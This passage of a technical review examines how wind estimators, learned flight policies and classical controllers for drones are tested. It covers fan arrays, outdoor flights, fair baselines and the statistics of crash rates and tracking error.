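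The classical baseline is also weak in steady wind because it lacks a PID controller's integral term, which sums past errors. The policy receives its own previous correction and could use it to build up a response over time. Some of what is listed in the table as general skill may therefore be a substitute for the missing term. The study shows that a wind estimate can improve this controller in simulation, but not that the combination beats good PID control or INDI.

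### Using the estimate to choose a path

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WAND*, use a disturbance estimate both to cancel wind and to decide where to fly among obstacles. A small network estimates the unexplained acceleration, $\hat{\mathbf a}^d$, from the last ten sets of measurements, which cover a third of a second. The drone subtracts it from the acceleration that the policy requests:

$$\mathbf{a}_{cmd} = \mathbf{a}_{des} - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^d$$

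The policy also receives the estimate and learns to keep more space on the downwind side. In training, it loses reward if an obstacle in that direction is closer than

$$0.5 + 0.3\,\lVert\hat{\mathbf a}^d\rVert \ \text{metres}$$

so a push of 2 m/s² calls for 1.1 metres of clearance. The safety margin therefore grows with the wind.

The main baseline cancels the estimated disturbance in the same way as WAND but doesn't give the estimate to the policy. In 12 simulated wind settings with 50 flights each, WAND's success rate was on average 8.3 percentage points higher than the baseline's. The difference was much larger on one fixed obstacle course with a 7.5 m/s crosswind. WAND completed all 20 flights with the wind from either side, while the baseline completed 12 with the wind from one side and none with it from the other. WAND moved its path to the opposite side of the obstacles when the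 wind reversed.

In indoor tests with fan wind of up to 7.2 m/s, WAND completed 18 of 20 flights and the baseline completed 13. If the two were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would occur about 13% of the time, so the real flights alone don't establish that WAND is more reliable. Two navigation systems without wind compensation completed 10 and 11 flights, but WAND's better results don't show which part of it helped.

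The comparison with the main baseline tests the wind input and the clearance reward together, and both seem necessary. In training, adding the wind input without the reward made little difference. The reward also had little effect unless the wind input's influence on the policy started at zero and increased gradually.

### Memory inside the policy

A policy with memory can learn to infer wind without a separate estimator. If its memory holds recent commands and how the drone moved, the policy has much the same information as the force calculation uses. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) trained such a policy to fly many different quadrotors.

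Training one recurrent policy directly by reinforcement learning showed no sign of working, so they divided the task:

1. They generated 1,000 random quadrotors with masses from 20 grams to 5 kilograms and thrust-to-weight ratios from 1.5 to 5.
2. They trained a separate teacher policy for each one. The teachers received the true motor speeds and the random external force.
3. They trained a single student policy to reproduce the teachers' motor commands while flying the same simulated drones. The student received only measurements available on a real drone and its own previous command.

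The right command depends on the motor speeds, the force and the type of drone, none of which the student receives. The student has to infer what it needs from past observations to match the teachers. Its memory is 16 numbers, which it updates at every step. The policy has 2,084 parameters and uses less than a tenth of the computing power available on even the smallest drone tested.

Eschmann and colleagues used a simple linear formula to read the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio fairly accurately from the policy's memory. They don't report doing the same for external force, so it is unclear whether the memory contains a recognisable wind estimate. But when they rested a tool on top of a flying drone, the drone held its altitude without a lasting error. Under a memoryless policy with a fixed response to altitude error, it would normally have sunk until the error produced enough extra thrust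 to support the tool.

Outdoors, the policy flew a larger quadrotor in wind of about 7 m/s, with gusts to 10 m/s. The drone reached 10 m/s over the ground and more than 15 m/s relative to the air, without visible instability. This is good evidence that a very small network can keep a drone stable in real wind. The paper reports no tracking error or baseline for these flights, so it is unclear how accurately the policy flew or how much its memory helped.

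Eschmann and colleagues think the RAPTOR policy infers acceleration from changes in velocity, and its failures suggest that it uses this estimate to adapt. On some drones with delayed velocity measurements, the policy caused slow vertical oscillations, and a delay of 10 to 30 milliseconds reproduced them in simulation. The researchers greatly reduced the oscillations by adding recent accelerometer data to the velocity signal.

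The DATT team also tried a network that inferred the disturbance from past measurements and actions, but found it less robust than L1 adaptive control. None of the policies in DATT, WAND, RAPTOR or Al Tasim and Sun's study was compared in flight with a full INDI position controller in the same wind, which would be the most useful test.

### Wrong estimates, slow estimates and saturated motors

Subtracting an estimated force helps only if the error in the estimate is smaller than the force itself, which may not be the case in light wind. When Al Tasim and Sun tested climbing flights in a 3 m/s wind, supplying the wind estimate raised the average horizontal error from 0.398 to 0.409 metres.

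Learned estimators can also be wrong outside their training range. Tang and colleagues trained WAND's estimator on winds of up to 7.5 m/s, then froze it and trained the policy in constant winds of 7.5 to 15 m/s, so the estimator was extrapolating in almost all of those episodes. The policy may have learned to work around the estimator's errors, but those errors could differ on a real drone. Before the fan tests, the team adjusted the estimator with ten minutes of real flight data. The fan wind stayed below 7.5 m/s, so the results don't show how the estimator would behave on a real drone in stronger wind.

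An accurate wind estimate can still arrive too late. With a three-second smoothing filter like that of Al Tasim and Sun, a sudden gust lasting 0.63 seconds raises the estimate by only 19% of the gust's strength, and the controller keeps correcting for the gust after it has passed. Their estimator suits the mean wind, but the drone needs fast feedback for everything else. INDI and WAND respond much sooner but are more sensitive to sensor noise.

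No estimate can help if the drone lacks the control authority to oppose the force. Saturated motors can also corrupt the estimate. WAND and Al Tasim and Sun's estimator use commanded thrust, so if the motors produce less than the command, the missing thrust looks like a downward push. The controller may then command more thrust, which widens the gap between commanded and actual thrust. Smeur and colleagues avoid much of this problem by calculating thrust from measured propeller speeds. O'Connell and colleagues leave flight near the motors' limits to future work.

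A software limit can be mistaken for a lack of thrust. In winds of 13 to 15 m/s, beyond the training range, Al Tasim and Sun's classical controller had an average error of 5.19 metres and a maximum of 47 metres, while the policy averaged 1.30 metres and never exceeded 3.8. They attribute the classical controller's failure to its 35-degree tilt limit. But countering drag in a 15 m/s wind takes less than a third of the sideways acceleration available at that tilt, and even their simulator's maximum wind of 20 m/s takes only about half. At that wind speed, drag alone would exceed the limit only if the drone were also flying upwind at nearly 8 m/s. The policy's corrections are applied after the tilt limit and can tilt the drone further, so some of its advantage may come from bypassing the limit.

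## Flight tests with fans and in outdoor wind

A flight test includes the real motors, sensors and airflow, and any effects the simulator's designers left out. But the more natural the wind, the less an engineer can control or measure it.

| Test | What an engineer can repeat | Typical gusts | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fan | Average flow | One narrow jet | The drone can drift out of the wind |
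| Fan array | Average flow and programmed changes | Small eddies and slow changes in speed | The steady region shrinks with distance |
| Enclosed wind tunnel | Average flow and programmed changes | Smooth flow, or small eddies from a grid | Walls confine the air |
| Outdoor flight | Almost nothing | Eddies from centimetres to hundreds of metres | The wind at the drone is hard to measure |

### Single fans

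A fan is cheap and pushes a small drone hard. Its average flow is the same in every test, but the gust a drone experiences also depends on the drone's path. A drone that drifts out of the jet because its controller is weak gets a shorter push than one that stays in place.

A fan test can also miss a difference between controllers. *Control of Fully Actuated Aerial Vehicles* (2026) compares INDI with a model-based geometric controller on a vehicle that can push in any direction without tilting. Under a constant force and torque, the geometric controller settled with a height error of 24 centimetres, compared with 0.3 centimetres for INDI. In a fan's gust, with a light plate under the vehicle to increase the effect, the two controllers had about the same position error, but the geometric controller had larger attitude deviations and more oscillation.

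The wind in a fan test can also be too strong for the baseline controller. *Adaptive SINDy* (2026) reports tests of a controller that fits a formula for the unexplained force on a Crazyflie, with four ducted fans placed 2 metres from the centre of the flight area. The adaptive controller completed all 15 flights, while the PID controller crashed on every attempt, so there were no tracking errors to compare. The crashes show only that this PID controller, with its particular gains, couldn't handle the wind, although the paper treats them as strong evidence that this kind of adaptation is necessary. The INDI controller in GustPilot, which fits no such formula, coped with fan wind on the same type of drone, though the fans were arranged differently. A test in gentler wind, where both controllers could complete their flights, would have been more informative.

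### Fan arrays and the size of their eddies

A fan array is a wall of small fans with separate speed controls. *Fan array wind tunnel* describes one with 1,296 fans in a square 2.88 metres wide. It can run with or without a tunnel around it and produce steady wind, changing wind or shear. Smaller arrays at the side can add vortices.

The wind is uniform in only part of the flow. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aerodynamic Characterization of a Fan Array Wind Generator*, measured the air behind a 40-centimetre array with all 100 fans at the same setting. Close to the fans, the jets were still mixing. One array width downstream, the speed along the centre line had levelled off and typically varied by about 3.5%. But turbulence spread inwards from the edges, and three widths downstream the region with less than 10% turbulence covered only a quarter of the array's area. If the 2.88-metre array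 behaves the same way, this region is about 1.4 metres wide 8.6 metres downstream, which leaves little room for a racing drone. Rahman (2026), in *Characterization of Jet Formation and Scalability of Fan Array Wind Generator*, gives scaling rules for estimating the usable region.

Engineers can add turbulence by switching off some of the fans. In *Turbulence enhancement of a fan array wind generator*, Cao, Shaqarin and colleagues (2025) tried this on a similar 40-centimetre array. A checkerboard of running and stopped fans gave a fairly even turbulence intensity of about 14%. When an optimisation algorithm chose the fan speeds, the intensity reached 28% at the sensors but was much less even.

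An intensity of 14% is also common outdoors, but the eddies there are much larger than in the checkerboard, where turbulence peaked 2.5 square widths downstream and even the larger squares were only 8 centimetres wide. Suppose Al Tasim and Sun's 2.59-kilogram quadrotor hovers in an 8 m/s wind with 10% turbulence, using the feedback controller from the earlier sections. With the horizontal length scale of 142 metres that the Langley formulas give at a height of 10 metres, the gusts cause a typical position error of almost 3 centimetres. At the same intensity but with a length scale of 8 centimetres, the error is about 0.3 centimetres, because small eddies pass before they can push the drone far.

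Speeding all the fans up and down together produces longer gusts. According to *Fine-scale characterization of urban atmospheric turbulence for reproduction in multi-fan wind facility*, earlier studies used this method to recreate the statistics and spectra of atmospheric wind, but only at one point, with every fan following the same command. This can test how a drone holds its position, but not how it handles a gust that hits one side harder than the other.

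### Walls, tethers and plates

The air a fan blows across a room has to flow back towards the fan. Li and colleagues used a 224-cubic-metre chamber. At full power, their array moved about 2 cubic metres of air a second, so it took almost two minutes to move a volume equal to the chamber's. At the same wind speed, the 2.88-metre array would move that much air in just over two seconds, so a drone in a chamber that size would also fly in the returning air.

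Tunnel walls keep air from spreading out around the drone. If the drone and its wake block 5% of the cross-section, the air passing them flows about 5% faster, which raises drag by about 11%. The propellers' downwash also hits the floor and can come back up into the test area. *Performance Evaluation of a Fan-Array Wind Tunnel for Advanced Aerodynamic Studies* (2025) describes a compact tunnel meant for unconfined flight tests. It produces wind with a uniform shear only one metre from the fans, whereas a traditional tunnel needs a long stretch of floor for such a flow to develop.

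A safety tether can make a controller look better than it is. If the tether runs from a point 2 metres above the drone and carries a tenth of its weight, it pulls the drone back with an acceleration of about 0.5 m/s² for each metre of sideways movement. The feedback controller supplies 4 m/s² per metre, so the tether increases the total stiffness by 12%. It also reduces the weight the propellers have to carry. A slack tether avoids these effects until the drone moves far enough to tighten it, but those large movements are the most important part of the test.

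Attaching a plate under the drone lets a weak fan create a strong disturbance, but it also changes the drone's mass and shape. The results therefore apply to a particular force, and are a poor guide to how the drone would fly without the plate at the same wind speed.

### Measuring wind at the vehicle

A hot-wire anemometer, which senses how fast air cools a thin wire, can record very fast changes in wind speed in an empty tunnel. Cao and colleagues took 10,000 readings a second. Measuring the wind near a hovering drone is harder because the drone also moves air. The propellers of Huang's 0.83-kilogram racer pull air down at about 8 m/s, as fast as many of the test winds, so a sensor near them would also measure their flow.

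An anemometer on a mast some distance from the drone avoids the propellers' airflow but measures different air. In the Dryden model, with the Langley length scales at a height of 10 metres, the correlation between gusts at two points 20 metres apart in the wind direction is 0.87 for along-wind gusts and zero for vertical gusts. The mast can therefore be used to measure the average wind and its slow changes, but not the vertical gust that hit the drone at a given moment.

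Larger aircraft can carry their sensors away from the disturbed air. The Cessna Citation II in the flight tests below, for example, has vanes on a boom. Small drones usually estimate the wind from their own motion instead.

### An octorotor in simulation and flight

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, flew a 10-kilogram drone with eight propellers outdoors and then repeated the flights in simulation. Twice a second, a PPO policy running on the ground adjusted the drone's horizontal velocity commands by up to 1 m/s along each axis, and a conventional autopilot carried out the adjusted commands. The policy had trained in random steady wind with turbulence and received an estimate of the force on the drone.

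The team estimated the wind velocity by letting the drone hold its height without controlling its horizontal position, then averaging its drift velocity. They added this wind and Dryden turbulence to the simulator. The table compares four real flights with two simulated ones along an E-shaped path, and one real flight with one simulated flight along a longer path.

| Path | Flight | Average deviation | Largest deviation | Time more than 2 m off |
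|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-shaped | Real | 1.18 m | 4.62 m | 15.9% |
| E-shaped | Simulated | 0.49 m | 2.00 m | 0% |
| Longer | Real | 1.29 m | 4.99 m | 20.7% |
| Longer | Simulated | 0.54 m | 2.04 m | 0.2% |

Coursey and colleagues describe the increase in deviation as around 100%, but by these figures the average deviation was about 2.4 times as large in real flight.

They then looked for the cause. Real and simulated flights don't line up in time, so they compared how often each measurement took each value. For each one they estimated a distribution $P$ from simulation and $Q$ from flight, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

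$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P\ln\frac{P}{M} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q\ln\frac{Q}{M}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It is zero for identical distributions and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap. If a simulated drone always faces north and the real one spends a quarter of its time facing each compass direction, the divergence is 0.38.

Positions and velocities had similar distributions in the simulated and real flights, but heading differed greatly. The simulated drone always faced the same way, whereas the real autopilot turned the drone towards each waypoint. The estimated forces also differed, partly because the estimator expressed them relative to the drone's heading. The difference in heading also showed up in the errors of two neural networks trained on simulated flights, one to reconstruct the measurements and the other to predict the next state. Both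 made their largest errors when the real drone flew south, facing the opposite way from the simulated one.

The heading was clearly a mismatch, but it may not explain most of the extra deviation. Coursey and colleagues note that the drone didn't stray much even when flying south. The real autopilot also differed from the simulated one, and the wind estimate may have been too low because a drifting drone takes time to reach the speed of the wind. A drone with the mass and drag area of Al Tasim and Sun's quadrotor would need 26 seconds to reach half of the 4.3 m/s wind estimated for the longer flight. Propeller drag would shorten this time, but averaging over a brief drift would still make the simulated wind too weak.

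Coursey and colleagues considered the deviation acceptable because the drone stayed within 2 metres of its path on average and never left a 5-metre corridor. They argue that many applications have that much room, so further work on the simulator might not be worth the effort. That is reasonable for open fields, but there were only five flights, in fairly light wind, and the largest deviation was 4.987 metres. The policy had been trained for a 2-metre corridor, and the real drone was outside it 16% to 21% of the time. All five flights used the policy, so they don't show whether it did better than the autopilot would have alone.

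### When the real drone was more stable

Real flight isn't always harder than simulated flight. Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017), in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy in a simulator without noise or drag. They then threw a real 0.67-kilogram quadrotor into the air, often nearly upside down and at about 5 m/s, and switched on the motors as it fell. They recorded the state at each launch and started a simulated flight from the same state.

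The real drone recovered more stably than the simulated one. Hwangbo and colleagues attributed this to air drag and gyroscopic effects, both missing from the simulator. The same drag that helps to stop a tumble in still air can push the drone off target in wind.

In a second test, the real drone flew between the corners of a 1-metre square. Its tracking error was larger than optimisation-based controllers would have had. The team blamed training without disturbances but didn't test this explanation. They also mention unknown motor behaviour, changing battery levels, wireless delay and disturbed air near the floor. An integral term, which responds to error accumulated over time, might have removed some of the error without any wind in training.

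Sensors can also cause the largest gap between simulation and real flight. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* reports real recoveries indoors, including some in wind and with an extra payload. The distance the drone drifted differed more from simulation than any other measure, which the paper attributes mainly to the optical-flow sensor. This sensor estimates motion from images of the ground and was sometimes very unreliable, a problem that more realistic wind in the simulator would not have fixed.

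### Learning during flight on a business jet

Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, tested a controller that learns during flight. The aircraft was a Cessna Citation II, and CS-25 is the European certification standard for large aeroplanes. The controller, which is not a neural network, starts each trial with no prior information about the aircraft. It moves the control surfaces for 20 to 25 seconds to fit a local linear model, then uses that model to learn which commands reduce future tracking error. Its task was to follow automatic pitch-rate or roll-rate commands.

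The companion paper, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, lists 36 trials, of which 7 failed. Five of the failures were among the first ten trials, when the controller learned in separate stages and then froze what it had learned. In two of them, the learned model had the wrong sign. Only 2 of the next 26 trials failed, both when the pilots extended the flaps to 40 degrees while the controller was active. (The pass mark was somewhat subjective, since two of the successes had an "oscillatory response".)

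These flights are good evidence that such a controller can learn to fly a real jet and adapt to some changes in its shape. Repeated trials in the same configuration also gave similar responses. But the flights are not evidence about wind, because the team lists learning under turbulence and wind as a requirement it has not verified. If a gust hits while the controller is fitting its model, it may fit the resulting motion as an effect of its own commands.

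### Gusts that nobody can replay

Liu, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Blimp Control*, trained a policy to correct a PID controller's commands in simulated winds of up to 1.5 m/s along each horizontal axis. When they flew the real blimp around a 40-metre square, the wind averaged 6 m/s, about four times the training limit. Drag increases with the square of airspeed, so a blimp holding its position in that wind experiences about sixteen times as much drag as at the training limit. The blimp still held its position in the gusts and reached several waypoints.

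The team also flew a well-tuned classical controller on the same course. The learned controller earned a higher total reward, although its tracking score was slightly worse. Liu and colleagues declined to compare the two flights because strong gusts came at different times, and the controller that flew through more of them would score worse.

This caution is justified, but some comparisons lack it. *Cascaded TD3-PID Hybrid Controller for Quadrotor Trajectory Tracking in Wind Disturbance Environments* (2026) supports its learned controller partly by noting that a PID controller deviated further at some moments in artificial wind. A stronger gust may have caused a large deviation at any one moment. In *Wind and Weather Facility for Testing Free-Flying Drones*, Noca, Catry and colleagues criticise outdoor tests for poorly documented conditions. Several of these researchers work for WindShape,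 which makes fan arrays, but their criticism is fair.

One remedy is to alternate the controllers. Suppose the wind rises by 0.5 m/s with each flight, from 4 m/s on the first to 7.5 m/s on the eighth. If controller A makes the first four flights and B the last four, A meets an average wind of 4.75 m/s and B 6.75 m/s, so B has to resist about twice the drag. If they fly in the order ABBAABBA, both meet an average of 5.75 m/s.

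Alternating between controllers cancels a steady trend but not random gusts, so the number of flights matters too. With the 142-metre length scale and an 8 m/s wind, the standard deviation of the gusts typically varies by 17% between five-minute flights, even if the weather doesn't change. If tracking error varies by the same amount, detecting a 10% difference between two controllers with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 45 flights with each. Those roughly 90 flights add up to seven and a half hours in the air, not counting battery changes. A few flights would be enough to detect a 50% difference.

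The other remedy is to record the wind and replay it in simulation, where every controller can be tested in exactly the same gusts, as in Al Tasim and Sun's paired tests with generated wind. The results depend on the accuracy of both the recording and the simulated drone. A recording from one point doesn't show the wind a few metres away, and a wind estimate based on the drone's motion includes the errors of the model used to calculate it. Replay can therefore show which controller copes better with a given wind in the simulator, but real flights are still needed to check whether the simulator models the drone accurately.

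## Designing a robustness evaluation

Replaying the same wind makes a comparison fairer, but the result still depends on which conditions the test includes, how well the engineers tuned each controller, how they count crashes and how many flights they make. They should settle these points before the first test flight, because otherwise they can easily adjust the test, even without meaning to, until their preferred controller wins.

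### The operating range

The claim that a drone "flies in winds of up to 10 m/s" is ambiguous, because 10 m/s could be the mean wind or the strongest gust. If the mean is 10 m/s and the turbulence intensity is 20%, the wind speed has a standard deviation of 2 m/s and occasionally reaches 16 m/s. Drag grows with the square of wind speed, so a hovering drone then experiences 2.6 times as much drag as at 10 m/s.

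An evaluation should therefore start with a list of the conditions the controller has to handle. This is an invented example for a 2.6-kilogram inspection drone:

| Quantity | Operating range | Tests beyond the range |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wind at flight height | 0–10 m/s | up to 20 m/s |
| Turbulence intensity | 5–20% | 30% |
| Length of single gusts | 5–150 m | 2 m and 300 m |
| Position bias | 0–1 m | 3 m |
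| Delay from measurement to command | 0–30 ms | up to 100 ms |
| Payload | 0–0.5 kg | up to 1.5 kg |

An evaluation should report the training ranges alongside the test conditions, because a 12 m/s wind may be within one policy's training distribution and outside another's. Readers also need the drone's mass, drag and thrust-to-weight ratio to work out how much of its control authority each wind uses.

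### From calm air to failure

The tests can then proceed in four stages:

1. Calm air, to measure how well the controller flies without disturbances.
2. One disturbance at a time, to find out which ones cause trouble.
3. Combinations of disturbances within the operating range.
4. Conditions beyond the training range, made steadily worse until the controller fails.

A drone can pass the second stage and fail the third. By Huang's drag estimate, a 10 m/s wind pushes a 27-gram Crazyflie with a force of about 0.27 newtons. Without a payload, the drone can produce 0.53 newtons sideways while holding its height, which is enough to hold its position in that wind. It can also just about hover with a 30-gram payload in calm air, but with that load it can produce only 0.21 newtons sideways, too little to hold its position in the same wind.

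Testing every combination is impractical. Six quantities at five levels each give 15,625 combinations, or about 780,000 flights at 50 flights per combination. Engineers can instead draw combinations at random. Latin hypercube sampling, which Al Tasim and Sun used to choose their winds, spreads the draws evenly across each quantity's range. For 100 test cases, it divides each range into 100 slices and draws one value from each. Random cases can still miss a rare, dangerous combination, and finding one takes a directed search.

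Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, provide open-source code for many of these tests, built on the simulator RotorPy. It includes two fixed classical controllers, four adaptive ones and a learned one. The main tests are:

| Test | Change to the simulation |
|---|---|
| Wind | Dryden turbulence around a mean wind |
| Payload | An off-centre weight appears or disappears during the flight |
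| Rotor fault | Each motor becomes weaker or stronger by a random factor |
| Latency | Commands take effect after a fixed delay |
| Model error | The controller has wrong values for the drone's size, mass and motors |

In calm air with a correct model, all seven controllers completed every flight, with position errors of 3 to 7 centimetres. The learned controller's position error was about average, but its heading error was 14°, compared with less than 1° for the others. Measuring only position would not have revealed the heading error.

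The suite finds a controller's delay margin by increasing the delay until the drone strays too far from its path. On a circular path, the geometric controller tolerated a delay of 60 milliseconds but failed at 70. That margin applies only to this path and error limit, and it might be smaller in wind.

Real computing delays also vary. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller*, measured how long a model predictive controller took to compute each command. It usually took about 2 milliseconds but occasionally more than 100, and the drone needed a new command every 20. They simulated a sudden change of target with four versions of the controller. All four completed the flight when commands arrived instantly, but three failed with the delays measured on a desktop computer, and all four failed with those measured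 on a Raspberry Pi 5. Limiting the number of calculation steps per command solved the problem. A small neural network takes about the same time for every command, an advantage that appears only in a test with realistic timing.

Zhang and colleagues' suite has an automatic severity sweep for the last stage. It widens the range of a disturbance step by step until the success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 10%, or the disturbance reaches a preset maximum. In one example, the wind rose from 0 to 5 m/s in steps of 1 m/s. All three controllers completed every flight, so the sweep did not reach their limits. Given the suite's drag coefficients, countering a 5 m/s wind uses only about a tenth of the simulated drone's sideways control authority.

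A success rate of 10% is also far too low to define a safe limit. Reporting the wind speed at which the crash rate first exceeds, say, 5% would be more useful. The suite draws each disturbance at random from the widened range, so successes in mild cases can hide failures in severe ones. Suppose the payload ranges from 0 to 200% of the drone's mass, and the drone always crashes above 150% but never below it. If the draws are uniform, the success rate is still 75%. Testing at fixed disturbance levels avoids this.

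Engineers also need many flights near the controller's limit, where tiny differences can decide the outcome. Dao and colleagues ran the same failing flight on two computers. It ended after 4.36 seconds on one and 3.30 seconds on the other because the computers rounded numbers differently.

### The same wind for every controller

Al Tasim and Sun's paired tests included 225 level-flight cases, covering every combination of five paths, five mean winds and three turbulence intensities, with three random draws for each. Another 144 cases covered climbs, with four paths and four mean winds. In the climbs, the policy reduced the average horizontal error from 0.73 to 0.44 metres, beating the classical controller in all 144 pairs, and it had the smaller height error in 141.

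Pairing helps because some gusts are hard for every controller. If the errors of controllers A and B have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_A-e_B) = \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

In the outdoor example in the previous section, detecting a 10% difference took about 45 flights with each controller. If both controllers could fly in the same gusts and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, about 11 pairs of flights would be enough.

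The simulator needs separate random-number generators for the wind and the sensor noise. If they share one, a controller that triggers an extra sensor reading changes all the gusts that follow.

The simulator's 20 m/s wind limit removed some of the strongest gusts from Al Tasim and Sun's 90 pairs of flights above the training range.

### Fair baselines

A learned controller can win simply because its designers spent more effort on it than on the baseline. *Leveling the Playing Field* identifies three such asymmetries in earlier comparisons:

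- **Objective.** Training optimised the policy for a precise score, while engineers tuned the classical controller by hand.
- **Data.** The policy trained on the paths used in the test, while the engineers tuned the classical controller for hovering.
- **Future path.** The policy received upcoming points on the path, while the classical controller received only the current one.

The paper tested these differences in 1,000 simulated flights along curved paths, using a quadrotor with a fixed arm. The table gives the average position RMSE in metres.

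| Treatment | Geometric controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the test paths, with the future path | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Tuned by hand | 0.167 | – |
| Optimised for hovering | 0.153 | 0.172 |
| No future path | 0.318 | 0.406 |
| Integral term instead of the future path | 0.350 | – |

Access to the future path mattered most. If only the learned controller receives it, its error is 63% smaller than the geometric controller's, compared with 14% smaller when both are treated equally. Automatic tuning and tuning on the right paths helped much less. According to the paper, DATT and the studies by Molchanov and colleagues and by Eschmann and colleagues all used classical baselines that nobody had optimised for the test's objective.

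The learned controller sometimes does better than the classical one when both are treated equally. On an ordinary quadrotor without the arm, it had a smaller position error (0.119 metres, compared with 0.158) and a better overall score. In a ball-catching test with the arm, it caught 65% of the fastest balls, while the geometric controller caught 30%. The two did about equally well with the slowest balls, at 99% and 97%, so a robustness test should include both slow and fast tasks.

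Dao and colleagues show how much tuning can change a ranking, even among classical controllers. They tried 12 settings for each of four controllers, used separate flights to choose each controller's best setting, and tested that setting on 50 figure-eight flights with varied vehicle parameters, a six-second push and random forces. A linear-quadratic regulator computes its gains from a linear model of the drone, and a sliding-mode controller applies a strong correction whenever the motion leaves a chosen path back to the target. The table gives average errors in metres.

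| Controller | Original settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.372 | 0.226 |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | 0.300 | 0.238 |
| Sliding-mode | 1.105 | 0.115 |
| Model predictive | 0.396 | 0.377 |

Tuning moved the sliding-mode controller from last place to first, but the search allowed a wider range for one of its gains than for the others. With the same relative range for every gain, the controller's error on 50 new flights was 0.228 metres, almost the same as PID's 0.231. An evaluation should therefore report the search range as well as the number of settings tried.

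### Crashes and tracking error

A crash rate is hard to interpret without the rule that defines a crash. Zhang and colleagues count a flight as failed when the drone is more than 5 metres from its target. *A Comparative Study of Nonlinear MPC and Differential-Flatness-Based Control* (2021) counts a failure when the drone leaves a box that extends 5 metres beyond the whole path, so on a wide path a drone can be much further from its target without failing. Dao and colleagues allow an error of 10 metres but also stop the flight if the drone's roll or pitch exceeds 69°. A drone 7 metres off target would fail the first test but might pass the other two.

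Leaving crashed flights out of the tracking error can make an unreliable controller look accurate. Suppose controllers A and B each make 100 flights and have an error of 0.3 metres in 90 of them. In the other ten, a strong gust raises A's error to 1.5 metres and makes B crash. If the evaluation drops the crashed flights, B has an RMSE of 0.30 metres and A has 0.55, so B looks better. *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024) reports a mild case of this, in which an adaptive baseline had a slightly lower error because the calculation included only successful flights.

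Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, avoids the problem by keeping every trial and limiting how much each one can contribute:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_{FA} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(e_i,\,e_{max})^2}$$

A failed trial counts as an error of $e_{max}$, which Shulman set to 2 metres. The formula was designed to test models that predict a drone's motion, but it also works for controllers. In the example, it gives 0.55 metres for A and 0.69 for B. If $e_{max}$ were 1 metre, both would score 0.43, so engineers should choose $e_{max}$ in advance and report the crash rate separately.

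Ending a flight early also distorts its measured error. Suppose a drone stays within 0.1 metres of its target for ten seconds, then drifts away at 2 m/s until the test stops it at 2 metres. Its RMSE up to that point is 0.36 metres, which looks acceptable. Counting the rest of a planned 20-second flight as a 2-metre error raises the RMSE to 1.37 metres.

A flight's length and starting error affect the result even when the aircraft doesn't crash. *Leveling the Playing Field* notes that short flights give more weight to the initial recovery, while long flights give more weight to the steady error. Reporting the first few seconds separately from the rest of the flight solves this problem.

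### Tail error, saturation and control effort

Averages can also hide how often a controller does very badly. In Al Tasim and Sun's tests above the training range, the classical controller's mean error at 10% turbulence intensity was 4.40 metres, but its median was 2.18, because a few flights went badly wrong. Across all intensities, the drone was more than 15 metres off in five of the 90 flights. A good report includes the median, a high percentile and the largest error. The largest error tends to grow with the number of flights, so it is only comparable between controllers tested on the same number. High percentiles are hard to estimate from a small sample. With 50 flights, there is only a 39% chance that the worst one exceeds the true 99th percentile.

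Engineers should record motor saturation, the share of time a motor spends at its limit, for each motor because it indicates how much control authority remains. Huang recorded only how often total thrust reached its maximum, but a single motor can reach its limit while total thrust is well below its maximum.

Control effort measures how violently the commands or the forces they produce change. Dao and colleagues calculated it from the applied thrust and torques $u$, scaled to the drone's weight and size:

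$$V = \frac{1}{\Delta t}\sum_k \lVert u_k-u_{k-1}\rVert^2$$

On the 50 new flights, this averaged 194 for the tuned model predictive controller and 1.5 for the linear-quadratic regulator. But the predictive controller's median was only about 1.7, and five flights accounted for more than 70% of its total. Sometimes its planner couldn't find an acceptable command and a backup controller took over, often with abrupt commands. When the planner received the future path, it never needed the backup.

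### How many flights are enough

If a controller completes 50 flights without a crash, its true crash rate could still be several per cent. For a true crash rate $p$, the chance of $n$ independent flights without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 50 flights the limit is 5.8%. Dao and colleagues give 7.1% because they use a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error on each side. In their first set of tests, the sliding-mode controller with its original settings completed all 50 flights. In the second set, drawn from the same range of conditions, it failed twice.

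Showing that the crash rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 flights without a crash, or about 4,700 flights if one of them crashes. At 30 seconds each, 3,000 flights add up to 25 hours in the air, so tests of this size usually have to be done in simulation, and their results apply only to the simulated drone.

Comparing two crash rates also takes many flights. To detect a difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, each controller needs about

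$$n \approx 7.85\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

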